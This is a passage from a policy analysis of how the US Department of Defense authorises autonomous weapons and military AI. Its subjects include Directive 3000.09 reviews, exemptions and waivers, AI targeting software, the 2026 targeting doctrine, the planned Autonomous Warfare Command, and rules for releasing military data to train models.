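The check on AI policy is weaker in practice because the Pentagon has not finished carrying out the plan that reviewers are supposed to measure weapons against. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Government Accountability Office found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts. Reviewers can still verify that a weapon follows the plan, but they have less guidance than the directive assumes.

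### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
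- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The exemptions for defence exist because nobody has time to select each target when thirty drones approach a ship at once, and warships have carried automatic guns against missiles for decades. An exempt weapon still needs a legal review, testing and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment, which can also take a long time. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

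The directive is much stricter about approving a weapon than about declaring it exempt. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the buying rules require programmes to document an exemption before formal development and again before fielding, but none of the three reviewers has to agree to the exemption. The service that wants the weapon can therefore classify it as exempt, subject to whatever checks its own acquisition chain provides.

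The commander who later uses the weapon is a second safeguard. Combatant commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt uses, or to modify it for such use. For example, a commander who has an automatic gun for defending a base cannot mount it on a truck and send it out to look for targets without that approval. This safeguard depends on the commander knowing why the weapon was exempt.

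A modified version of an approved weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially". Smaller changes still require testing. The Congressional Research Service adds that if machine learning alters how a system operates, testers must recheck that it has kept its safety features.

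### What the working group does

The three officials run large organisations and are unlikely to read a boat's test data themselves. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports them. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair and approves its charter. The other members represent the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, the general counsel (the Pentagon's chief lawyer), the CDAO, the director of operational testing and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Companies have no seat because all members are government employees or serving officers. The services whose weapons come up for review have no seat either.

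The group helps the reviewers consider the interests of the whole department but does not approve anything itself. If a service asks, the group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and which problems are likely to come up. Services don't have to ask for this advice and may lawfully ignore it.

The group could still have considerable real authority. If it tells three busy officials that the patrol boat's tests were too easy, one of them will probably want an explanation before signing. On Aghion and Tirole's account, reviewers are in a stronger position when they can check the evidence, and the testing director's representative is the member best placed to do so. The range of views in the group has narrowed since the CDAO came under Michael, because two members who used to report through separate chains now answer to him.

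### Legal review and operational testing

The legal review is separate and also applies to exempt weapons. The secretary of the Navy would have to ensure that lawyers examined whether the boat is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that go to senior review. Lawyers would ask, for instance, whether the boat can be aimed at military targets accurately enough to be lawful at all. Even if they find the boat lawful, the three officials do not have to approve it. The officials might refuse because an accident could cause the United States to lose the use of an ally's port. Senator Ruben Gallego raised this risk in a letter to Hegseth about the directive and asked whether adversaries might try to cause such an incident deliberately (Gallego 2026).

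The third process, operational testing, checks whether the weapon works under realistic conditions and against an enemy trying to defeat it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves test plans and evaluates results for the largest programmes and any others the office chooses to oversee. If those did not include a twelve-metre boat, the Navy would run the tests itself. The director has no veto in the senior review, but the reviewers need test results before they can approve fielding. After the job cuts of 2025, the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

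### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries involved may request a waiver, so the Navy would have to persuade one of them first. The directive does not define "urgent" or set an end date for waivers.

It also does not require the other reviewers to consent. For example, the under secretary for policy might refuse to approve the patrol boat, and a month later a hostile navy might start attacking ships near the harbour. The under secretary for acquisition could then go to the deputy secretary, who can let the boat sail despite the refusal.

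The waiver covers the senior review and its list of checks, but the directive's separate rules on legal review and testing still apply. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. LawAI, which studies AI law, lists this provision among the act's most important ones on AI.

### The patrol boat and the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart that reduces these rules to a few yes-or-no questions. A weapon follows the ordinary route if the answer to any question about earlier approval or exemption is "yes", and goes to the three officials if every answer is "no".

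No one has approved an earlier version of the patrol boat. The boat selects vessels itself, so it is not semi-autonomous. Its machine gun is lethal, and it guards a harbour, not other uncrewed craft. It is harder to decide whether the boat qualifies for the exemption for defending a base with people on it, since that exemption can cover a weapon stationed some way from the base. But the boat patrols a whole area and may fire on any vessel it classifies as hostile, including one that is not attacking anything, and most vessels have people aboard. It therefore needs the senior review. If any of the three officials refuses, the flowchart ends with the instruction not to develop or field the system.

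The Navy could avoid the review by narrowing the boat's job. For example, the software might fire only at uncrewed explosive boats racing towards the pier, while an operator watches and can stop it. That version has a good claim to the exemption, even though the hull, the gun and most of the code are the same. The claim rests on the intended use, which the Navy itself describes.

If an operator picks each target and the boat only aims and fires, the boat is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, as long as it has no autonomous mode. If the company leaves in a setting that lets the boat choose targets when it loses contact with shore, and the Navy intends to use that setting, the boat needs senior review even if an operator normally chooses the targets.

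A boat that stays beside a crewed destroyer and shoots at incoming drones is exempt from the senior review under the same conditions as the harbour version: an operator supervises it, it fires only at materiel, and the attacks are sudden or massed. For a boat that defends itself or other uncrewed boats, the text does not limit the exemption to sudden or massed attacks. A navy could therefore send an armed, uncrewed boat into dangerous water and let it fire in its own defence without that review, restricted mainly by the operator's supervision and the limit to materiel.

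Suppose the three officials approved the original boat and it has been in service for a year. The company replaces the targeting model with one that also recognises jet skis, and the Navy wants to use the boat in a river full of fishing traffic. The algorithm, the targets and the environment have all changed, so the boat almost certainly needs two new reviews. A repair to the camera's software would need only testing. It is less clear whether a retrained model that does the same job slightly better in fog would need new reviews. The programme office has an incentive to call that change minor and can do so without agreement from anyone outside the office.

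Finally, the Navy may want to try the boat out with a fleet before deciding whether to buy it. The directive does not count testing, exercises or experiments as fielding, so the boat can take part in an exercise without the second approval. It still needs the first if it has already entered formal development. Fielding does include placing a prototype into operational use, so a prototype that guards a harbour against real enemies for a month is fielded, even if the Navy calls it an experiment.

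### The record of reviews

Very little is known about how often the Pentagon has used the process. Officials reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 update, they repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later, Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, suggested that a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones might soon force decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

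Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, the secretary must also report to the defence committees each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should be able to see from these reports and the notices of waivers how the process works in practice. No figures from either appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons.

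Even a published count would be hard to interpret. If no weapon had needed the review by 2019, the services may have had no interest in autonomous weapons, kept an operator in charge of targets to avoid the review, or made their weapons fit the exemptions. A record with no refusals would be equally hard to interpret, because a service that expects a veto will not submit the weapon. Knowing how many weapons the programmes have declared exempt, and on what grounds, would help more, but the reporting laws, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, do not mention exemptions.

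### Whether the review is a loophole

Critics see the directive as a way to get autonomous weapons approved, although it is presented as a restraint. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks they pose. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the new version seemed intended to make it easier to advance autonomous weapons by clarifying the process they must go through.

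People who worked on the policy agree with part of this description but don't see it as a problem. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text had grown from 15 pages to 24, which at first looked daunting to officials working on robotic weapons. But experts told Breaking Defense that the flowchart and the working group made the process easier to follow and added no major new limits. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original directive, published a guide to the changes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

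Defenders can also argue that the review deters bad proposals. A programme manager who would have to convince three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, twice, has a strong reason to let an operator choose the targets. But this argument is in tension with the case for clarity. Some of the deterrence before 2023 presumably came from the mistaken belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons, and a clearer text weakens that effect.

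American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the charge that the directive is a loophole for otherwise illegal ones is unconvincing. Without the senior review, they would face only the ordinary approvals, tests and legal review. Gallego, who fears a hasty rewrite, praised the existing procedures for keeping weapons within geographical limits and allowing people to stop them. The charge is much stronger against the exemptions, which depend on a weapon's intended use, as described by its own sponsor, and on definitions that people still dispute. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating those definitions, at a time when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Requiring the working group to confirm every exemption would address the problem more directly than adding checks for weapons that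 already go to review.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill, would put a review into law. The review would start earlier, before prototyping, and each approval would expire after three years. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the bill's language for its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's text as writing the existing review into law, but the senators' bill would change who approves.

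Under the bill, the research under secretary would verify a weapon both times, and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition would lose their vetoes. The research under secretary could also temporarily waive the updated legal review for a weapon sent to a real conflict, which the 2023 waiver does not allow. For some weapons that no operator continuously monitors, any congressional defence committee could block an exemption by objecting within 30 days. A president might contest that power, since the Supreme Court struck down a similar veto by one house of Congress in 1983.

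A single approver would make it easier to tell who was responsible for a bad decision, but would remove the separation Fama and Jensen recommend between proposing decisions and ratifying them. Michael could promote a technology for years and then decide whether it was safe enough to field.

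## Who authorises AI software and commands its use in operations

The patrol boat needs the senior review because its software can fire the gun. Suppose the Navy installs the same software in a harbour control room. The software analyses the radar and camera feeds, marks a vessel as hostile and recommends a helicopter attack. A watch officer reads the recommendation and decides. A mistake could kill the same fishermen, but the three senior officials never review the system. A security official decides whether it may run on the network, and a commander decides whether to act on its recommendations.

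### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, such as the chatbots on GenAI.mil and agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) that draft campaign plans. Software that helps to aim a weapon can fall under the directive, but usually as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition of these weapons, software may find and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator only has to keep control over which targets to engage.

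American forces were using Maven Smart System, the command platform that the CDAO supplies, in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. He was deciding how to fund and manage Maven, not whether its target recommendations are good enough.

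### Whether the kill chain is a weapon

The kill chain is the steps from detecting a target to striking it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which runs this chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive already defines autonomy by who selects and engages targets, so it should not matter whether the software selecting them runs in a drone or on a server. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons.

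CSIS draws its evidence mainly from Ukraine, where drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone, which its forces coordinate through software called Delta. A single small attack drone can take three to six people to operate, so CSIS expects the coordinating software to take over more of the decisions and eventually choose targets.

One objection to a new definition is that the directive may already cover the dangerous case, in which software picks a ship and launches a missile at it with no person choosing the ship. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment and people they need, so this software is arguably part of an autonomous weapon system. A new definition would remove the doubt, but it would also cover much other software. CSIS wants the directive to cover any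 agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which might include one that schedules fuel for bombers.

Even under the proposal, the harbour control room's software would not need senior review, because it would count as semi-autonomous as long as the watch officer selects each target. Calling it a weapon would mainly help by requiring realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and controls that those operators can readily understand, which even exempt weapons need. The Pentagon could get most of that benefit by imposing the same requirements on all software that recommends targets, without giving the three officials more cases to review.

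Tan, who opposes a wholesale rewrite of the definitions, agrees that it is unclear which one covers planning agents. He also points out that some weapons can already run without an operator and count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires one to be in charge. The White House ordered an annual review of the directive, which will give the Pentagon regular chances to settle this.

### What an authorisation to operate covers

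An authorisation to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running software on a military network. Under Instruction 8510.01, the Pentagon's rule on cybersecurity risk, an "authorising official" makes this decision. The head of a service, command or agency appoints a senior officer or civilian to the role. Staff can prepare the file, but they cannot accept the risk on the official's behalf.

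The software's owner first works out how much harm a leak, tampering or an outage would cause, then installs protections to match, such as encryption and access logs. An assessor tests these and lists the weaknesses, and the owner writes a plan for fixing them. The authorising official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow it only for testing or refuse it. For example, the official might accept a known flaw in one component for 90 days because a unit needs the tool now and the network's other defences make the flaw hard to exploit. If an intruder does exploit it, the official has to explain the decision.

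An ordinary authorisation lasts up to three years. Some teams have a continuous authorisation, which lets them release updates without a new signature as long as they keep monitoring the system. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would move towards this kind of constant, automated monitoring more generally.

Reciprocity means that the official who authorises software for one network relies on evidence from another network's assessment. If the Army has assessed a planning tool, the Navy's official can use the Army's evidence instead of repeating the tests. She still decides whether to admit the tool, because her network has different users, data and connections. In 2024 Hicks, then deputy secretary, told officials to use reciprocity unless the security risk was too great. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further and directs the CDAO and the chief information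 officer to use their powers to ensure rapid reciprocity. Air University quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers such as these authorisations now count as "operational risks".

Hegseth's complaint has some merit. If ten networks each spend three months assessing the same tool, one after another, the last will get it after two and a half years. But if the other nine rely on the first network's assessment, any flaw the assessor misses may end up on all ten.

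None of this establishes that the software is fit for targeting. The assessor checks whether an enemy could tamper with the model but does not test how well it normally tells fishing boats from attack boats. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass the harbour in a week and ten are hostile. The software flags nine of the ten, but also 2% of the 990 harmless vessels, or about 20. Even if the network is perfectly secure, the watch officer sees about 29 warnings, of which only 31% are right.

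Another rule, an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026, requires each part of the Pentagon to assess the risks of every AI tool for each use, verify before deployment that the tool performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterwards (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The Navy would therefore have to judge the control-room software as a targeting aid, even if the same model had already performed well at summarising emails. But the organisation that wants the tool also verifies it, which is a weaker check than the three vetoes over the armed boat.

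### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's strategy also directs the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the newest models to be available for use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to make the ability to meet this schedule "a primary procurement criterion" for models. Hegseth reasoned that troops should not work with models that are months or years old.

The order requires the CDAO to make fast deployment possible. It does not oblige every unit to adopt every model, and several people can still refuse one:

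- The CDAO can decline to buy it, for instance if it fails the benchmarks for "objectivity" that Hegseth ordered in the same memo.
- An authorising official can keep it off her network on security grounds.
- The service or command that would use it can hold it back if it has not performed well enough for a particular task.
- A commander can leave it out of an operation.

Each of them now has to justify a delay to superiors who have declared that "speed wins". Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive some requirements or take a dispute to someone more senior. An authorising official who points to a specific flaw in the software has a fairly strong case for delay, stronger than that of an officer who just wants another month to see how the model behaves.

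Thirty days may be enough to retest a single tool. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check the new model's answer in one realistic case, 300 cases take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. But if 40 military tools depend on the same commercial model, retesting them all takes 4,000 hours, which would occupy about 25 analysts for a month. They would have to start again when the next version came out. It would be sensible to give office workers the new model at once and keep the tested version in targeting tools until somebody has checked its replacement. The strategy does not forbid this, but it does not distinguish between the two uses.

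### The commander's decision

Once a system is in service, the combatant commander decides whether and how to use it, or delegates that decision to a subordinate. The law of war and the rules of engagement limit any strike, whatever software helped to plan it. Under the law of war, forces may attack only military targets, and not where they expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rules of engagement are orders on when troops may use force. The secretary approves the standing rules, and commanders can tighten them for their own troops.

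The directive adds that commanders must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in line with how the weapons were designed, tested and approved and how their operators were trained. As with exempt weapons, commanders need specific approval to use or modify one for anything else. If the three officials approved the patrol boat for a harbour, an admiral can send it out on fewer nights or tell the operator to confirm every shot, but without specific approval she cannot have her staff change the software so that it also attacks speedboats along the coast, even if the rules of engagement would let a crewed ship do so.

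Tan describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The commander chose the formation, so the weapon was semi-autonomous at launch. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether she has chosen those too, or whether she would be accountable for an unlawful strike on one of them. She can avoid part of the problem by ordering the swarm to turn back if the formation breaks up.

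These limits on use and modification do not apply to software outside the directive. If a planner asked an office chatbot to suggest targets, the main obstacle would be the September instruction, under which targeting ought to count as a new use with its own risks. The commander could still ignore the suggestions.

Commanders have less freedom to ignore AI altogether. In January Hegseth told every combatant commander to appoint an officer responsible for integrating AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can lose funding after a review.

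### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg revealed the change in June after seeing internal documents, and Amoussou (2026) summarises its report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

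How much this matters depends on which steps AI starts. The doctrine's previous edition, from 2018, divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage afterwards. Few people would object to an AI system starting a step such as looking for launchers when a radar detects a missile, but starting an attack is quite different. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, interprets the doctrine as moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. Amoussou's account does not go that far. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. The official was describing today's tools, whereas the doctrine also looks ahead to later ones.

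Doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, but it does not override Directive 3000.09. If a commander connected the control-room software to a missile launcher and let the software choose and attack ships while an officer only watched, she would have created something very like an autonomous weapon. She would need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

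Supervision also differs from approval when people are short of time. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, so he can check only 12 an hour. The other 48 strikes wait if each one needs his approval, but go ahead unchecked if strikes proceed unless he stops them.

The number of proposals is likely to rise. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one tool built for speed and notes persistent concerns about governing such agents. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate it. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint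 Chiefs, compared the choice of pace to running with scissors.

An officer who has the right to approve an AI program's proposals may still approve them without checking. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this when a superior is overloaded and a subordinate has the information, and here the program is the subordinate. A commander can counter this by limiting how many proposals each officer receives per hour, but some targets will then escape.

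### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would change who equips the forces that use autonomous weapons, and perhaps who commands them. Hegseth said in a speech on 30 September 2026 that it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units so that troops and engineers can adapt drones together.

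In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command beneath an existing combatant command, but he now intends a separate one under a four-star officer. According to the November memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon has approved the command's mission and will send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Even without the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants, the command needs legislation to begin operating by 1 October 2027 as planned.

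The main gain would be speed. Suppose an enemy starts jamming the patrol boat's link to the shore. Today the regional command reports the problem, the Navy or the new drone office decides whether to fund a fix, and a contractor changes the radio. A commander with her own budget and engineers could order the change that week, and the crews who reported the fault could test it. Having one buyer might also end some duplication. CSIS found that the services were building separate command networks alongside Maven, and argued before the September announcement that a single cross-service body should integrate autonomous systems.

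The merger would weaken a check that a separate customer provides. At present the Navy buys the boat and certifies its operators' training, while Central Command can say that the boat does not work and leave it in port. A commander who has chosen the boat, spent a billion dollars on it and certified its crews has reasons to blame poor performance on the weather. She would also control much of the evidence her superiors would need to disagree with her.

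Special Operations Command combines the two roles on a smaller scale. It partly remedies the problem by relying on the services for most ordinary equipment and having an assistant secretary of defense oversee its equipping and training, much as a service secretary would. No comparable civilian post has been announced for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The services will keep some part in it because each is to set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

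The drone office that Hegseth created in June could act as another check, because its head can keep a system out of the field and does not answer to any combatant commander. If the office stays outside the new command, it can refuse a boat that the command wants. If the command absorbs it, one organisation would propose, approve and deploy the boat, and the senior review would matter much more. Hegseth has not announced a decision.

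It is also unclear who would give the boat its orders. The mission statement in the November memo includes building unmanned systems and delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean supplying drones to the regional commands or using the drones in combat directly. If Central Command keeps control of operations in its region, its commander can still refuse a boat she does not trust.

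## Who can release or withhold military data for AI

The patrol boat's software is trained on recordings of fishing boats and attack boats so that it can tell them apart. The company that writes it has some recordings, but the most useful ones show real small craft in the waters where the boat will patrol. Those come from Navy ships and aircraft, so someone in the Navy has to hand them over. Since January 2026, the CDAO has been able to order their release, within limits.

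### Owning, holding, granting access and training

Suppose a Navy task force in the Middle East has 3,000 hours of infrared video of small boats. The US government owns the video, and the task force holds it, meaning it stores and looks after the files. Granting access is a separate power, because an official may let an analyst watch the video on a secure computer without giving her a copy. Permission to train a model on the video is harder to reverse. The official can end the analyst's access later, but engineers usually have to retrain a model to be sure of removing something it learned.

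The Pentagon long let commercial models on its secret networks read classified data but not train on it, according to The Decoder. A March 2026 plan the publication describes would let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data in secure environments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances. The risk is that a model trained on surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could later reveal them to people not authorized to see them.

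In May Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told Congress about much larger ambitions. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described national computing centres that would train the largest models on classified data, and regional centres that would adapt models to local equipment and dialects. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were discussing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Such tuning does not require classified data, since engineers can also use unclassified manuals and doctrine.

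### Why a unit might refuse

The task force's commander has several reasons to withhold the video. It reveals from how far away the Navy's cameras can identify a boat, which a smuggler or an enemy would like to know. Some of it may exist only because an informant told the Navy where to look, and someone who compared the times and places could identify the informant. Other military data, such as medical and personnel files, contains private information about the troops.

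She may also worry about misuse. If her ships filmed mostly by day and in calm water, software trained on the video could fail at night, and people might blame her data. Even without these worries, she gains little by agreeing. The company and the Navy get better software, while her unit has to prepare the files and suffers most if they leak.

### The rule before 2026

The earlier rule came from a memorandum by the deputy secretary, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). It contains five "data decrees":

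- share data as widely as possible, because all of it is a resource for the whole department;
- list data in a common catalogue, with instructions for connecting to it;
- let other computer systems collect the data automatically, through interfaces that do not depend on one company's technology;
- store data so that it can move between different hardware and software;
- protect it with up-to-date encryption, monitoring and control of access.

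The first decree bars the task force from withholding the video on the ground that it is "ours". But the decrees gave nobody a quick way to overrule a refusal. The Pentagon's chief data officer, whose work the CDAO later took over, had a right of access to all the department's data. In a dispute between other offices, however, he was only to "facilitate the adjudication". He could watch the task force's video and urge its commander to share it with the company's engineers, but if she still refused, someone with authority over her had to give the order.

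### The January 2026 change

Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War allows the CDAO to direct the release of any Pentagon data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. Cleared users are people the government has vetted for access to secrets. The strategy does not define "valid purpose", which may mean only that users must need the data for their official work, as ordinary secrecy rules already require for classified information.

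A unit that denies a request from the CDAO must justify the denial to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, within seven days. He then either fixes the problem himself or escalates it to the deputy secretary. The strategy does not mention upholding a denial, though he can presumably accept a good reason. It also sets no deadline for his decision or the deputy secretary's. In a speech quoted in GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), Hegseth said units that refuse "better have a good justification".

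The strategy also gave the services and other parts of the Pentagon 30 days to send the CDAO their data catalogues. The catalogues matter because an official cannot ask for the task force's video without knowing it exists.

### One refusal, step by step

The company asks the patrol boat's programme office for the 3,000 hours of video, and the programme office asks the task force, but the commander refuses. The seven-day rule covers only requests from the CDAO, so the programme office persuades the CDAO to make the request.

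The commander refuses again on 1 March and has until 8 March to justify her refusal to Michael. Her staff write that the video reveals the range of the Navy's cameras, that 400 hours of it came from missions for an intelligence agency, and that an ally supplied another 300.

Michael first decides that the company's engineers may use the 2,300 hours that only the Navy has a claim to, provided the engineers have clearances, work on a government server and receive copies without the range readings. He asks the under secretary for intelligence and security to decide on the 400 hours, and asks the ally for permission to use the 300.

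The commander thinks an expert could still estimate the range from the pictures alone. The strategy gives her no right to appeal to the deputy secretary herself, but she can complain to her superiors, and the secretary of the Navy can raise the matter with him. She also knows far more than Michael about what the video reveals. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, he may end up accepting her judgement unless somebody else can check it.

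The commander can also delay. While her staff are "still reviewing" a request, she has not denied it, and the strategy sets no deadline for an answer. The CDAO can respond by ordering her to release the data. But the strategy does not explain when the office should make a request, which the commander can refuse, and when it should give an order.

### Data that the CDAO cannot release alone

Hegseth told the under secretary for intelligence and security, rather than Michael, to give intelligence data "parallel treatment" and to set up ways of using it within the same 30 days. Intelligence data is handled separately partly for legal reasons. The armed forces work mainly under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence agencies mainly under Title 50, with different rules and different committees in Congress. Stanley said that two of the Pace-Setting Projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, were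 breaking down barriers between the two kinds of data. The Central Intelligence Agency is outside the Pentagon, so neither under secretary can order it to release anything.

Originator control is a restriction that an agency can place on a classified document. Anyone who receives the document must ask that agency before passing it on, even to a person with the right clearance. If the Navy receives a report on smugglers' boats with this restriction, it can read the report but cannot forward it to a company without the agency's permission. The agency may be protecting an informant the Navy doesn't know about. Training an AI model on restricted documents makes the rule harder to apply. Engineers who want to use 500 such reports from five agencies need permission from all five, and an agency could reasonably argue that every later user of the model is a new recipient.

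The Privacy Act of 1974 covers files on American citizens and permanent residents. It bars an agency from disclosing a file without the person's consent unless an exception applies, such as the one for the agency's own staff who need the file for their duties. The act would restrict a project to predict which sailors will leave the Navy, but it does not protect foreign fishermen in the task force's video. Hegseth cannot set the act aside, because Congress passed it.

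President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting Americans' privacy when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called this language "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, though the Privacy Act does in some cases.

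An ally usually shares secrets under an agreement that forbids the recipient to pass them on or use them for a new purpose without the ally's consent. Hegseth could order the commander to hand over the ally's 300 hours, but he cannot consent on the ally's behalf, and the ally could respond by sending no more. Shared systems make it harder to keep track of whose data is whose. Stanley described one such system, which the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid to Ukraine and which runs the Pentagon's data platform.

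The CDAO can give orders to parts of the Pentagon but not to a company. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the government can generally do as it likes with technical data if it paid for all of the development. If the company paid, the government can usually use the data internally but cannot give it to a competitor. Under the AI strategy, programme managers are to demand documented interfaces, so that another firm can connect to a system without the original contractor's help. An interface makes it technically possible to extract data, but who may use the data still depends on the contract. The Navy would therefore be wise to settle who gets the recordings the patrol boat makes before it signs the contract.

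### The data and model exchanges

Trump's memorandum promotes data sharing between agencies as well as within the Pentagon. The White House gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defense and energy, and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate" joint exchanges of AI data and models. The exchanges must work across several secure networks and serve tasks the agencies share.

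The order sets a date for starting the exchanges but not for finishing them, and a small trial between two networks might satisfy it. It puts none of the four officials in charge and leaves each agency's legal powers unchanged, so any of them can still withhold data.

Sharing models instead of data could get around some refusals. An agency might train a model on its secret reports, then give the Navy the model but not the reports. The Navy would gain much of the benefit of the reports, but a clever user might be able to extract parts of them by questioning the model. The agency would need to test for this before sharing the model.

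### From Advana to the War Data Platform

Much of the Pentagon's shared data sits on Advana (short for "advancing analytics"), a platform created by the finance staff. Deputy Secretary Feinberg split the platform into three parts in a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). The War Data Platform supplies data to AI agents and other software across the department. Advana for Financial Management supports the Pentagon's attempt to pass a full audit for the first time, on its 2028 accounts. A third team sorts through the remaining applications and moves the useful ones to the War Data Platform.

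The comptroller, who runs the Pentagon's finances, appoints the manager of the financial part and is to have "the same independence and control as a Service". The CDAO oversees all three teams and reports to the deputy secretary every 45 days.

By August the War Data Platform drew on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Stanley said that during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, his office had connected dozens of new data feeds as commanders asked for them. In June the government gave Accenture Federal Services a five-year contract worth up to $821 million to integrate the platform. A former senior defence official complained that the Pentagon had hired "the same type of firm" that caused the earlier problems. The Pentagon replied that the contract requires measurable results within six months.

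Pentagon financial officials now depend on the War Data Platform too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that they cannot modernise all their old systems by 2028, so they feed data from 70 critical ones into the platform and check it there.

The evidence on security is mixed. In May the Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported that the CDAO's office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems to Advana without first making data-sharing agreements for them. It had also granted access to 26 of the 29 users with special privileges without accurate and complete request forms. MeriTalk reports that officials blamed staff turnover and shortages, among other things. The office rejected ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations, including one to make the missing agreements immediately. It plans to use such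 agreements only where a system has unusual requirements.

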